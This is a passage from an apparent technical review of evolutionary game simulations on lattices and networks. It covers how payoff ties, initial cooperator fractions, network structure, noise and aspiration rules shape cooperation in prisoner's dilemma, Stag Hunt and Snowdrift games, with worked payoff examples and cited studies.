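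Multiplicity also depends on who is linked to whom. Zhuk and colleagues studied networks where half of the players had two neighbours and half had three, and found steps at b = 2, 3 and 6. Changing the proportions of the two groups changed how steep the steps were but not where they occurred. They then rewired the links without changing any player's degree, making players with equal degrees more likely to be linked in some networks and less likely in others.

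The effect is easiest to see if each player has one strategy and only ties between linked players count. The candidate b = 3 then occurs only on links between two players of degree three, and b = 6 only on links between players of unequal degree. Two linked players of degree two never tie, because the cooperator earns at most b/2 − 1 and the defector at least b/2. If they are not linked but share a neighbour, they can tie at b = 2, when one is a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours and the other a defector with one. In a random network of 600 players, about 270 of the 750 links join two players of degree three, and about 360 join players of unequal degree. If players link to players of the other degree as much as possible, these numbers become 150 and 600, so fewer pairs can tie at b = 3 and more at b = 6. If players link only to others of the same degree, the candidate b = 6 disappears.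 The steps also changed clearly in the simulations, especially when players with equal degrees were linked. Counts based on the actual links predicted the steps better than counts based on degrees alone.

A candidate value of T matters only if the population contains a pair of players whose payoffs tie there, which depends partly on the start. In the three-neighbour network with S = −0.4, a lone defector among cooperators has three cooperating neighbours, each of which has two, so the defector's fate changes only at T = 0.53. Two linked cooperators among defectors have one cooperating neighbour each, and the defectors beside them usually also have one, so the relevant value is T = 0.2. At T = 0.4, where the game is a Stag Hunt, the lone defector and the pair of cooperators both disappear. Khalil and colleagues conclude that different initial cooperator fractions may lead to different transitions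 from the same list of candidates.

A payoff tie does not determine the direction of the jump, either. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) describes a Snowdrift game with T = 1.4 on a lattice with some empty sites. Cooperation jumps at S = 0.4, where a cooperator and a defector earn the same if each has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. Cooperation jumps up or down depending on how many sites are occupied, and the jump is much larger than on a full lattice.

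### Frozen domains and flickering borders

The cooperator fraction is level between two jumps, but players may still be changing strategy. Besides the absorbing states of full cooperation and full defection, Khalil and colleagues distinguish two long-run outcomes at θ = 0. In what they call quasi-absorbing states, connected groups of players keep one strategy forever, while players on the borders between these groups continue to switch. In mixed states, all players change strategy from time to time. At θ = 0, a population that enters a set of quasi-absorbing or mixed states cannot leave that set, but it continues to move around within it.

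Their illustrations use random regular networks of 600 players with three neighbours each. The frozen groups appear in a Stag Hunt (T = 0.55, S = −0.4), and the mixed state appears in a Snowdrift game (T = 1.55, S = 0.4). Quasi-absorbing states also occur in the prisoner's dilemma, but they contain only a few cooperators there.

A small example shows how such cooperators survive. Let T = 1.2 and S = −0.4, and suppose three cooperators are linked in a triangle. Each also has one neighbour outside the triangle. These three outsiders are distinct and not linked to one another, and everyone outside the triangle starts as a defector. Each member of the triangle earns 1.6 and its outside neighbour earns 1.2, so the members never switch. When an outsider looks at its neighbour in the triangle, it copies that neighbour and starts to cooperate. It then earns only 0.2, while its two other neighbours,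 both defectors, now earn 1.2. It defects again as soon as it looks at one of them. The outsider looks at the triangle member in one third of its revisions and at a defector in the other two thirds, so it cooperates a third of the time.

The same argument applies to longer rings of cooperators, but not to an open chain, because the cooperator at each end has only one cooperating neighbour. Large random networks have few short rings, which helps to explain why so few cooperators remain. With three neighbours per player, the expected numbers are about 1.3 triangles and two rings of four, whatever the size of the population. When T exceeds 1.6, even a ring cannot survive.

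### What randomness does

When θ is above 0, the copying probability rises smoothly through one half at a tie instead of jumping, so the long-run averages of a finite population also change smoothly with the payoffs. Khalil and colleagues found that the steps become slopes, which are still steepest near the predicted values.

Even when players copy only those who earned more, cooperation depends on how they respond to small payoff differences. Zhuk and colleagues also simulated the weak game on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks of 500 players. When the probability of copying a better earner was proportional to the difference in payoff, cooperation fell smoothly as T rose. When even small differences made copying likely, the curve had plateaus separated by steps at values of T equal to ratios of whole numbers, n/m.

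A proportional response does not remove every jump. Yun, Masuda and Kahng (2010), in *Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game*, used this response in the weak game on a scale-free network built by repeatedly replacing each link with a diamond of links. The share of players who always cooperated was discontinuous at T = 2, which they attribute to the regular construction of the network. A tie can still matter because the probability of copying is zero on one side of it and positive on the other, so an arrangement that is frozen just below the tie can slowly dissolve just above it.

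Randomness can also destroy the quasi-absorbing states. On a finite network with θ above 0, a player can always copy a neighbour who earned less, so every population eventually ends in full cooperation or full defection. How long this takes depends on θ. Khalil and colleagues raised θ at T = 0.65 and S = −0.4, a Stag Hunt. Up to θ ≈ 0.02, populations stayed close to their frozen domains. Above this value, every run ended in full cooperation or full defection. Full cooperation was most likely at an intermediate θ, and higher values favoured defection. The variation between runs peaked near θ = 0.02, and Khalil and colleagues interpret the change as a discontinuous transition in large populations.

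The length of the run probably matters as well. In this game, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 1.6 and a defector with two earns 1.3, a difference of 0.15 in the model's scaled units. The cooperator mistakenly copies this defector with a probability of about 2 in 10 million at θ = 0.01, 1 in 2,000 at θ = 0.02 and 1 in 23 at θ = 0.05. Below 0.02, hardly any errors occur in the 30,000 time steps, while above it they keep moving the borders. As with the drops under the aspiration rule, the critical value would probably be somewhat lower in a much longer run.

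In the prisoner's dilemma, a θ of 0.05 was enough to eliminate the few remaining cooperators. The triangle at T = 1.2 and S = −0.4 shows why. One of its members copies the defector beside it in about 1 of 67,000 comparisons at θ = 0.01, but in 1 of 10 at θ = 0.05. After that member defects, the other two each have only one cooperating neighbour and soon defect too.

In the Snowdrift game with S = 0.4, the mixed states persist over a wide range of θ, but at T = 1.2 they give way to full cooperation once θ is large enough. At T = 1.18, cooperation is complete at θ = 0, falls as θ rises, and then recovers. Neither pattern can be carried over to the prisoner's dilemma, where S is below P.

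For the prisoner's dilemma itself, the evidence on randomness is mixed. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke let players copy a neighbour with a probability that depended on the payoff difference. As the temptation rose, the population passed continuously from full cooperation through coexistence to full defection. Randomness can also raise the level of cooperation. In *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, Wu and Holme (2009) compared three kinds of lattice and found that cooperation peaked at zero noise, at a medium level, or at both, depending on the temptation and the local pattern of links.

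On the networks with degrees three and five, Zhuk and colleagues likewise found a level of randomness that maximised cooperation, and it was lower for larger b. Noise also affected which candidates produced a step. At low noise, cooperation changed near b = 7.5, but at twice their usual noise level, cooperation did not develop there at all. The candidates are the same at both noise levels because they depend only on the payoffs and the degrees.

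## Copying neighbours: how the number and placement of the first cooperators matter

Payoff ties determine the values at which cooperation can jump, but a tie has an effect only if the population contains the players who tie. Most of the imitation simulations described so far started with half the players cooperating, placed at random, so almost every small arrangement of cooperators and defectors appeared somewhere on the network. A start with 10% or 90% cooperators lacks some of these arrangements, and the same payoffs can then lead to a different outcome. Tanimoto (2015), in *The impact of initial cooperation fraction on the evolutionary fate*, argues that the convention of starting at one half can produce misleading conclusions, and that researchers should choose the initial fraction and its arrangement to suit the application. For example, a biologist who asks whether rare cooperative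 mutants can spread needs to start with a fraction close to zero.

### Small groups among defectors

In this example, players on a square lattice play the one-parameter benefit-cost game with their four neighbours. Setting r = 0.2 gives T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. At the start, a small group cooperates and everyone else defects. All players then update at the same time, each copying the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours.

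Two adjacent cooperators have one cooperating neighbour each and earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 each. The six defectors around them earn 1.2 each, so both cooperators defect in the next round. In a two-by-two square, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The eight defectors around the square touch one cooperator each and earn 1.2, so they all start to cooperate. The group grows from 4 players to 12, then to 20 and 32.

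| First cooperators | Best-paid cooperator earns | Best-paid defector beside them earns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.8 | 1.2 | Gone after one round |
| Two adjacent | 0.4 | 1.2 | Gone after one round |
| Three in a line | 1.6 | 1.2 | Become a cross of five, then stay |
| Three in an L | 1.6 | 2.4 | Alternate between two positions |
| Two-by-two square | 1.6 | 1.2 | Keep growing |

The L does worse than the line because the defector in its inner corner touches two cooperators and earns 2.4.

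*Spatial social dilemmas* examined the weak game at T = 1.4, where every comparison in the table has the same winner. The two-by-two square was again the smallest cluster that could grow, but smaller groups and lines disappeared within the first rounds. A line of three survives in the table because it is alone. In a random start, other cooperators are usually close by, and they raise the payoffs of the defectors in between. This can happen even to squares. If two squares are separated by a single column of defectors, the two defectors directly between them touch a cooperator on each side and earn 2.4. The four cooperators facing the gap earn 1.6, so they all defect.

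If one square were always enough, the chance that cooperators take over a lattice of N players would be about

1 − (1 − ρ0⁴)^N,

because four particular players all cooperate at the start with probability ρ0⁴. For 10,000 players this gives 6% at ρ0 = 0.05, 63% at 0.1 and 99% at 0.15. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, derived this estimate and found that it exceeds the share of simulations in which cooperators actually took over. They attribute the difference to nearby cooperators, which can stop a cluster from growing or even destroy it. The estimate also depends strongly on the size of the population. With a million players the chance at ρ0 = 0.05 is above 99%, so a threshold in ρ0 found on a small lattice may be much lower on a large one.

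The network affects which groups of cooperators can grow. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman simulated 1,000 to 10,000 players with four, six or eight neighbours each, on ordered lattices and on random networks. When ρ0 was 0.5, some cooperators always survived, and more survived on the ordered lattices. When ρ0 was 0.1, some runs lost every cooperator, and with six or eight neighbours this happened more often on the ordered lattices. A group of three cooperators always loses on these lattices, because some of the surrounding defectors are next to two or three members of the group. On a random network, a defector is rarely next to more than one. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours can then convert all its other neighbours if T is below k/(k − 1).

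Whether an ordered lattice helps cooperation therefore depends on ρ0. The average over all runs can also be misleading at low ρ0, because it combines runs that end with no cooperators and runs that end with many.

On a ring, clusters of cooperators differ only in length. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) finds that when players there copy their neighbours, some payoffs require two adjacent cooperators to guarantee that cooperation spreads, and others require four. With 100 players, the expected number of places with four cooperators in a row is 0.01 at ρ0 = 0.1 and about six at ρ0 = 0.5.

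### Decline, then growth

Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, divide a typical run into two periods. In the enduring period, defectors exploit scattered cooperators and ρ falls quickly until only compact clusters of cooperators remain. In the expanding period, defectors next to these clusters switch to cooperation and ρ rises again. If no cluster survives the enduring period, the run ends in full defection.

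The simulations had 10,000 players on rings, square lattices, random regular networks and scale-free networks, with up to 100 runs per setting. All players updated at the same time, each copying the best earner in their neighbourhood. On the square lattice with four neighbours and r = 0.2, the game of the worked example, final cooperation was highest when the initial fraction of cooperators, ρ0, was about 0.15. Most runs with a lower ρ0 ended in full defection. Runs with a higher ρ0 always kept some cooperators, but fewer than the runs from 0.15 in which cooperation survived.

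Shigaki and colleagues explain this by the number of cooperator clusters that survive. When the initial fraction of cooperators is 0.15, only a few clusters survive, and each has room to grow. The average cluster becomes larger and more compact in both periods, while the number of clusters falls. When the initial fraction is 0.85, the enduring period breaks the cooperators into more and smaller clusters. As these expand, they soon meet and leave defectors trapped between them.

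Trapped defectors persist because they earn more than the cooperators beside them. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.6, while a cooperator next to it has at most three cooperating neighbours and earns at most 2.8, so the defector never switches. It also does not spread if each cooperator beside it has a neighbour surrounded by cooperators, since that neighbour earns 4.

A population with a high ρ0 also contains isolated defectors, which spread at first. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4.8, more than anyone else, so all four of its neighbours copy it. Each of the four new defectors then has three cooperating neighbours, and the cross of five defectors stops changing. A population of 10,000 that starts at ρ0 = 0.99 has about 100 defectors. Their number grows to roughly 500, so the cooperator fraction falls to about 0.95.

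Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein had earlier found the same reversal in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a lattice of 40 × 40 players with R = 3, S = 0, T = 3.5 and P = 0.5. When players interacted only with their four nearest neighbours, cooperators became the majority almost regardless of ρ0. In a second version, players also interacted with their neighbours' neighbours, and some pairs counted twice. Starting from ρ0 = 0.5, cooperation nearly vanished within three rounds and then recovered to 0.95. Starting from 0.75 or 0.9, it ended lower, with the cooperators split into more separate domains. A lower ρ0 led to more cooperation if the cooperators survived, but made them more likely to die out.

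An intermediate initial fraction of cooperators, ρ0, can also be best when the network itself changes. In *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2011), players gain new links mainly according to their payoffs. Cooperation survived when ρ0 was 0.2, and cooperators took over completely for a much wider range of temptations when it was 0.6. That range was narrower again when ρ0 was 0.8.

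Starting with more cooperators sometimes leads to less cooperation, but Shigaki and colleagues found that a higher initial fraction of cooperators (ρ0) usually led to more cooperation on scale-free networks. *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (2026), which studies networks that favour links between similar players, also finds that cooperation emerges only above a critical initial mass of cooperators, whose size depends on the payoffs.

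Collisions between clusters also affect how long a lattice takes to settle. *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* describes a lattice that started with 5% cooperators and reached a repeating cycle after four rounds, because the surviving clusters never met. Even a simple start can take a long time to settle. With T between 1.8 and 2, a lattice of 99 × 99 players that started with a single defector in the middle went through more than a billion different patterns before it began to repeat, with 96 cooperators left.

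### When cooperators connect across the lattice

Populations with the same fraction of cooperators can differ in whether those cooperators form one large domain or many small ones. Percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled sites connect across a lattice, can distinguish these cases by whether there is a giant cluster, a connected group that contains a fixed share of the population however large the lattice is.

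Yang, Rong and Wang (2015), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, looked for giant clusters of cooperators in the weak prisoner's dilemma on square lattices with four neighbours. At each step, one randomly chosen player copied the best earner in its neighbourhood. They averaged results over 1,000 to 20,000 runs on lattices with sides of 100 to 1,600 players, and took the threshold in ρ0 to be the value where the curves of a statistic for different lattice sizes cross.

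| Temptation T | Threshold in ρ0 for a giant cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | 0.7551 |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | 1 |
| 3/2 to 2 | 0.9553 |
| above 2 | 1 |

The threshold is constant within each of these ranges, and the boundaries between them fall where two payoffs are equal. If players never changed strategy, randomly placed cooperators would form a giant cluster from about ρ0 = 0.59. Copying therefore breaks up the giant cluster in populations that start between 0.59 and 0.755, even though more than half of the players still cooperate in the final state at the threshold.

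A single defector among cooperators helps to explain the odd order of the thresholds. The defector earns 4T, so one of its neighbours copies it. Each of the two defectors now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. If T is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 earned by a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate, and the pair stays unchanged. Clusters of defectors then split the cooperators into separate groups only if more than a quarter of the players defect at the start.

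If T is between 3/2 and 2, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3T, which is more than the 4 a sheltered cooperator earns, so it converts another neighbour. A defector with only two cooperating neighbours earns 2T, which is less than 4, so it converts no sheltered cooperator. A chain of defectors therefore grows at its ends until each end runs into other defectors. Cooperators beside the chain earn at most 3, less than its members, so they cannot convert it back. Under these conditions, fewer than 5% defectors at the start are enough to break up the giant cluster.

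When T is between 4/3 and 3/2, the chains of defectors also grow, but 2T is below 3, so cooperators can reconvert parts of them. The chains keep breaking and regrowing instead of freezing, and the defectors spread. Yang and colleagues started one lattice with a single defector in this range, and it ended as a net of defectors with many small islands of cooperators. The giant cluster of cooperators can therefore survive at T = 1.6 and ρ0 = 0.97 but not at T = 1.4, even though the temptation is lower.

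For T below 4/3, final cooperation rose steadily with ρ0 in these simulations, whereas Shigaki and colleagues found that it peaked at ρ0 near 0.15. The games differ slightly, but the difference in updating probably matters more. An isolated defector grows into a pair when players revise one at a time, but into a cross of five when they all revise at once, so a high ρ0 harms cooperators more under synchronous updating.

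Yang and colleagues found only continuous transitions, in which the largest cluster grows smoothly from zero above the threshold. They classify the transition for T below 4/3 as ordinary percolation and the one for T between 3/2 and 2 as the variant invasion percolation with trapping, because the sizes of the largest clusters scale differently. *Percolation in spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2015) instead classifies all its transitions as ordinary percolation. It also reports that, on a triangular lattice with six neighbours and small T, cooperators form a giant cluster from any initial mixture.

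On random networks the change can be abrupt. *Cooperation percolation in spatial evolutionary games* (2019) reports two transitions on these networks for the Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and the Snowdrift game. At one, the largest cluster starts to grow continuously from zero, and at the other it jumps from a small share of the population to a very large one.

### Which pattern gives way first

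Aydogmus also compared pairs of slightly different 50 × 50 lattices after a single round, using 30 random starts per setting. An arrangement is unstable if the number of players who differ between the two lattices grows on average.

The payoffs at which the disturbance begins to grow depend on ρ0. Each boundary follows a payoff tie in an arrangement that is common at that density. With R = 1 and P = 0, the main ones are:

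| ρ0 | Arrangement | Tie | Where the boundary appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Two adjacent cooperators among defectors | S = (T − 1)/3 | Snowdrift game |
| 0.2 | Border where both sides have two cooperating neighbours | S = T − 1 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.5 | Sheltered cooperator near a defector with three cooperating neighbours | T = 4/3 | Prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift game |
| 0.5 | Bent border, cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and defector with two | T = (3 + S)/2 | Prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift game |
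| 0.8 | Lone defector among cooperators | T = (3 + S)/4 | Stag Hunt |

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.4 and S = −0.1, which lies between the two ties listed for ρ0 = 0.5, disturbances grow in the first round from ρ0 = 0.5. They shrink from ρ0 = 0.2, because that random start contains almost no cooperators with four cooperating neighbours. The share of such players is ρ0⁵, which is 3% at ρ0 = 0.5 and 0.03% at ρ0 = 0.2. From ρ0 = 0.8, a changed player is often a lone defector, and its neighbours copy it in any prisoner's dilemma, so the boundary between growing and shrinking disturbances lies outside the prisoner's dilemma for this start.

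These differences fade as the population evolves, which is why the long-run limits in the previous section were the same from all three starts. At ρ0 = 0.2, sheltered cooperators appear only once the surviving clusters grow, so a test of the first round alone would miss an instability that develops later. At T = 1.4, S = −0.1 and ρ0 = 0.2, small disturbances shrink at first, but larger ones can persist indefinitely. Aydogmus confirmed that they persist on lattices of up to 200 × 200 players and in runs of up to 100,000 rounds.

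### Permanent cooperators and hubs

On networks with unequal degrees, the number of links a cooperator has can matter more than the shape of its cluster. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* (2007), Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues simulated the weak game for many values of ρ0 on Erdős–Rényi and scale-free networks of 4,000 players with four neighbours on average. Each player compared its total payoff with a random neighbour's and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The runs lasted at least 10,000 rounds before measurements began, and the results were averaged over at least 1,000 networks and starts.

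After the initial period, the players fall into three groups: permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and players who keep switching. The average cooperator fraction is

ρ = (share of permanent cooperators) + (share of switchers) × (share of time they cooperate).

On Erdős–Rényi networks, the initial fraction of cooperators, ρ0, did not affect the share of permanent cooperators at any temptation T. A higher ρ0 still raised the average fraction of cooperators, ρ, mainly at high T, because it produced more players who kept switching strategies and fewer permanent defectors. Above a certain T, cooperation survived only if ρ0 exceeded a threshold that rose with T.

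At high temptations, the permanent cooperators on these networks occupied rings, like the triangle in the previous section. The network's structure fixes the number of suitable rings, and the randomly placed initial cooperators only have to fill them, so ρ0 has little effect on the number of permanent cooperators.

On scale-free networks, cooperation had no such threshold and survived even from small ρ0 wherever the two strategies could coexist. Yet the average ρ depended on ρ0 at all temptations, and more strongly than it did on Erdős–Rényi networks. The share of permanent cooperators depended moderately on ρ0 for T below 1.7 and hardly at all above that. At these higher temptations, nearly all players above a certain degree cooperated permanently and almost none below it did. The permanent cooperators always formed a single connected group that included the best-connected players.

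Hubs have this role because of their total payoffs. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, 25 of whom cooperate, and T = 1.4. If the hub cooperates, it earns 25. A neighbouring defector with only two neighbours of its own earns at most 2.8, so it is likely to copy the hub. Each neighbour that switches to cooperation raises the hub's payoff. If the hub defects, it earns 35 and its neighbours copy it too, but each cooperator that switches to defection lowers the hub's payoff.

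In *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chen, Fu and Wang tested what happens when cooperators or defectors occupy the hubs first. They placed the initial defectors at random, on the best-connected players first, or on the least-connected players first, which left the hubs to the cooperators. The players played the weak prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks of 3,000 players with an average of four neighbours. Each player compared total payoffs with a random neighbour and copied that neighbour with a probability given by the Fermi formula. Chen, Fu and Wang let the game settle for 10,000 rounds, then averaged each result over the next 1,000 rounds and over 30 networks.

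| Where the first defectors are | Result |
|---|---|
| On the best-connected players | Cooperation falls sharply as T rises; cooperators die out at every T once more than 50% of players start as defectors |
| At random | Cooperation is high for most settings, but falls and varies strongly between runs when nearly everyone starts as a defector and T is high |
| On the least-connected players | Cooperation stays high at almost any T, even from a small share of cooperators |

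The critical share of defectors, above which cooperators disappear, depends on T. At every T, this share was highest when the first cooperators occupied the hubs. This placement also led to full cooperation fastest.

The 50% limit for defectors on hubs arises because the less-connected half of the players have very few links to each other. Cooperators confined to that half have hardly any cooperating neighbours, so they cannot form clusters, whatever the temptation to defect. A random start with the same number of cooperators puts some of them on hubs, which are well connected to each other.

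The same initial fraction of cooperators, for example 40%, can lead to the extinction of cooperation or to near-complete cooperation, depending on which players cooperate at the start. Part of this effect arises because each player's payoffs are added up over all neighbours, which favours players with many neighbours. If players instead compare average payoffs per neighbour, hubs lose much of their advantage, and scale-free networks support less cooperation.

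### Copying only when dissatisfied

The enduring period is dangerous for cooperators because every player may copy a better earner at every opportunity. In *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012) let players copy only if they earn less than their aspiration. A dissatisfied player picks a random neighbour and copies it with a probability given by the Fermi formula.

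The simulations ran the weak prisoner's dilemma with synchronous updating on square lattices of 100 × 100 to 400 × 400 players, and random updating gave similar results. Half of the players cooperated at the start. At an aspiration m of 0.2 per neighbour, the share of cooperators settled at 0.47 for every temptation T. At m = 0.4 it was 0.7 up to T = 1.6, and at m = 0.6 it was close to 1 up to T = 1.2. At m = 0.8 cooperation collapsed even when T was barely above 1. At m = 2 nobody can be satisfied, so the rule becomes ordinary imitation, and cooperators survived only for T below 1.05.

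In a two-by-two square of cooperators, each member earns 2 in total. If 4m is at most 2, the members are satisfied and never consider switching, so the square cannot shrink. The defectors around the square earn T. If T is below 4m, they are dissatisfied, and when they compare themselves with a cooperator in the square, they almost always copy it. The square therefore spreads when m is between T/4 and 0.5, which for T = 1.2 means between 0.3 and 0.5.

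| First cooperators | Fate at T = 1.2 |
|---|---|
| One | Dies out at any m above 0 |
| Two adjacent | Stay as they are up to m = 0.25, die out above it |
| Two-by-two square | Stays as it is up to m = 0.3, spreads up to 0.5, dies out above it |
| Two adjacent rows across the lattice | Stay as they are up to m = 0.3, spread up to 0.5, expand little or not at all above it |

Liu and colleagues' results show that the outcome can depend on the initial conditions, although they describe the rule as promoting cooperation regardless of them. At m = 0.6 and T = 1.2, a random start with half cooperators ends in almost full cooperation, but a single square of four cooperators dies out. Cooperation is robust to unfavourable starts only where the cooperators in a small cluster are satisfied and the defectors beside it are not.

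The rule also keeps aspirations fixed, but Shi, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in Spatial Prisoners Dilemma Game*, let each player's aspiration move 1% of the way towards its latest payoff in every round. They ran each setting 20 times, with 100 × 100 players and 100,000 rounds. When aspirations started at 0.4 per neighbour and half of the players cooperated at first, cooperators died out for T below 1.6 but kept a share of more than 0.2 for T above 1.6. With fixed aspirations, cooperation is instead high below 1.6 and low above it.

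At T = 1.2, cooperators recover at first and occupy most of the lattice after about 100 rounds, as in the two-period account. But their aspirations rise with their earnings. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 in total, so its total aspiration climbs from 1.6 towards 4, passing 3 after about 87 rounds. From then on, a single defecting neighbour is enough to make the cooperator dissatisfied, and it may copy that neighbour. If it does, its defection makes the next cooperator dissatisfied, and defection spreads through the lattice. By round 200 almost no cooperators remain.

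A single player with three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour can trigger the chain reaction. It earns 1 as a cooperator and 1.2 as a defector, both below its initial aspiration of 1.6, so it switches back and forth. Its neighbours' payoffs rise and fall as it switches, and their aspirations rise above the lower payoff. If T is at least 1.6, the same player is satisfied as soon as it defects, so it stops switching and the chain reaction does not start.

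In 100 runs for each value of ρ0 at T = 1.2, cooperators survived in some runs only when ρ0 was above 0.95, and in every run only when it was above 0.99. These thresholds match how often the trigger, a player with exactly three defecting neighbours, occurs. On a lattice of 10,000 players, the expected number of such players is about five at ρ0 = 0.95 and 0.04 at ρ0 = 0.99. On a lattice of 160,000 players, it would still be 0.6 at ρ0 = 0.99, so cooperators would need an even higher ρ0 to be almost sure to survive.

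## Hysteresis and coexisting states, and how to tell them from slow change

The simulations in the previous section started every run afresh, so they could not show hysteresis. A population can also leave a level of cooperation it has long held, even when no parameter changes. Hysteresis and such shifts can both be signs that two states exist for the same parameters, but a slow approach to a single state can look much the same.

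### Raising and lowering the temptation

Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperation in changing environments*, slowly varied the temptation T in the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks of 120,000 players. Players copied better-earning neighbours by the same rule as in the simulations of Poncela and colleagues. The researchers first let the population settle at a value of T where about half of the players cooperated. They then lowered T in small steps until almost everyone cooperated, raised it until almost everyone defected, and lowered it again. Each step started from the final arrangement of cooperators and defectors in the previous step.

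When the change in T was reversed while both strategies were still common, ρ retraced its path. The paths up and down differed only if the rarer strategy had become very rare. On Erdős–Rényi networks this threshold was about 0.2% of the players, or 240 of them, and all 1,000 networks behaved this way. A population that had come this close to full cooperation had more cooperators as T rose than at the same T when it was falling. One that had come this close to full defection had fewer cooperators as T fell than at the same T when it was rising.

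The lag comes from the clusters of permanent cooperators, each with a fringe of players who keep switching. On the Erdős–Rényi networks, the clusters changed as follows:

| T | While T rises | While T falls |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1.16 | One cluster with almost all players | Small clusters slowly join the largest one |
| 1.23 | About 160 clusters, the largest with 15% of the players | About the same |
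| 1.23 to 1.5 | Fewer and smaller clusters | About the same |
| 1.6 | A few small clusters | One very small cluster, which starts to grow |
| 1.8 and above | One very small cluster | One very small cluster |

As T rises, defectors barely reduce a cooperative cluster that contains nearly everybody until T reaches about 1.16, when the cluster breaks up quickly. A population that has passed the tipping point, typically at T = 2 or more, keeps only one cluster, which is too small to benefit from the cooperators who come and go around it. As T falls, new clusters form only when it reaches about 1.6. Below 1.23 the clusters have to join up, which takes longer than the break-up did.

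Poncela and colleagues found that ρ0 hardly affects the number of permanent cooperators on Erdős–Rényi networks. This probably differs from the result above because the cooperators are in different places. A random start with few cooperators scatters them over the whole network, so most places where a cluster can form have some cooperators nearby. After a period of high temptation, the few surviving cooperators are all in one place.

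Only about 5% of 5,000 scale-free networks showed strong hysteresis. In those, cooperation returned to 99.9% only when T had fallen below 1, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspected that their sweeps had not gone far enough on the other networks. Under imitation, a strategy that dies out cannot return, so a sweep has to stop before either strategy disappears. They therefore forbade players to abandon a strategy once only a few still used it (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the minimum), and then all 100 networks they tried showed strong hysteresis. *Discontinuous Absorbing State Transition in (1+1) Dimension* (2010) uses a similar remedy in a physical model, where a small rate of spontaneous change lets the system leave its absorbing state.

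Random regular networks always gave reversible curves, and the paper suggests that hysteresis requires unequal degrees. This suggestion calls for caution, since most of the scale-free networks also looked reversible until the sweep went further.

### Flips and breakdowns within a single run

A population can also change its level of cooperation while every parameter stays fixed. In *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2024) studied the weak game and subtracted a cost γ from each player's payoff for every link the player has. The cost cancels when two players with the same number of links compare their total payoffs, but a hub with 50 links loses 25 times as much as a player with two.

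Researchers simulated 10,000 players with an average of 12 neighbours and a temptation payoff of T = 1.5. At each update, one randomly chosen player copied the strategy of the highest earner in its neighbourhood, or adopted the opposite strategy with probability 0.001. Every run started with half the players cooperating (ρ0 = 0.5) and ran for 100,000 rounds before measurements began. At a cost of 0.40 nearly everyone cooperated, and at 0.48 cooperators and defectors coexisted. At 0.46 the population switched back and forth between these two states. This switching did not occur on Erdős–Rényi networks.

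The authors estimate the critical cost from a lone defector among cooperators. The defector has the average degree k and earns k(T − γ). Its neighbours have more links than average, because a player with many links is a neighbour of many others. Their mean degree on this type of network is K = k ln(N)/4, so a cooperating neighbour earns (K − 1)(1 − γ) − γ. The two payoffs are equal when

γ = (K − kT − 1) / (K − k).

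For k = 8 this gives 0.52 at T = 1.5 and 0.21 at T = 1.9, which the paper describes as a good match to its simulations. For k = 12 and T = 1.5 it gives 0.55, noticeably above the 0.46 at which the flips occurred.

More than two levels of cooperation can coexist on real social networks. Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003), in *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, ran the weak game on the contacts within two internet communities, on a network of email contacts and on a karate club. Players copied their best-earning neighbour but, with a small probability (typically 0.001), made the opposite choice by error. The cooperator fraction ρ stayed near one level for a long time and then stepped to another. In a run of 100 million rounds, a histogram of ρ had several distinct peaks, and their positions did not depend on the error rate. When errors were switched off, ρ stayed within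 0.008 of its current level.

An error by a single well-connected player could cause a step, but only for a few such players and only in certain arrangements. The best-connected players in these networks had few links to each other. Removing the links among a few hubs in artificial scale-free networks produced similar steps. Linking all the hubs to each other instead replaced the steps with larger spikes, in which ρ left its level and soon returned.

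Kim, Trusina and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence*, had found such spikes on a lattice of 32 × 32 players with eight neighbours each. Players compared average payoffs, copied their most successful neighbour and chose at random with probability 0.001. One influential player also had one-way links to about a fifth of the population. Those players could copy it, but it did not play with them or copy them. At T = 1.3, ρ stayed near 0.76 without the one-way links. With them, it occasionally collapsed and then recovered exponentially, the shortfall shrinking by a factor of e every 4.4 rounds.

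A collapse starts when the influential player defects while at least seven of its eight neighbours cooperate. A cooperator earns at most 1 per neighbour. By defecting, the influential player earns 1.3 × 6/8 = 0.98 if six of its neighbours cooperate, but 1.3 × 7/8 = 1.14 if seven do, which is more than any cooperator can earn. All of the roughly 200 players who observe it then defect in the next round. Its own neighbours also defect, so its payoff falls, and cooperation spreads again from the remaining cooperators.

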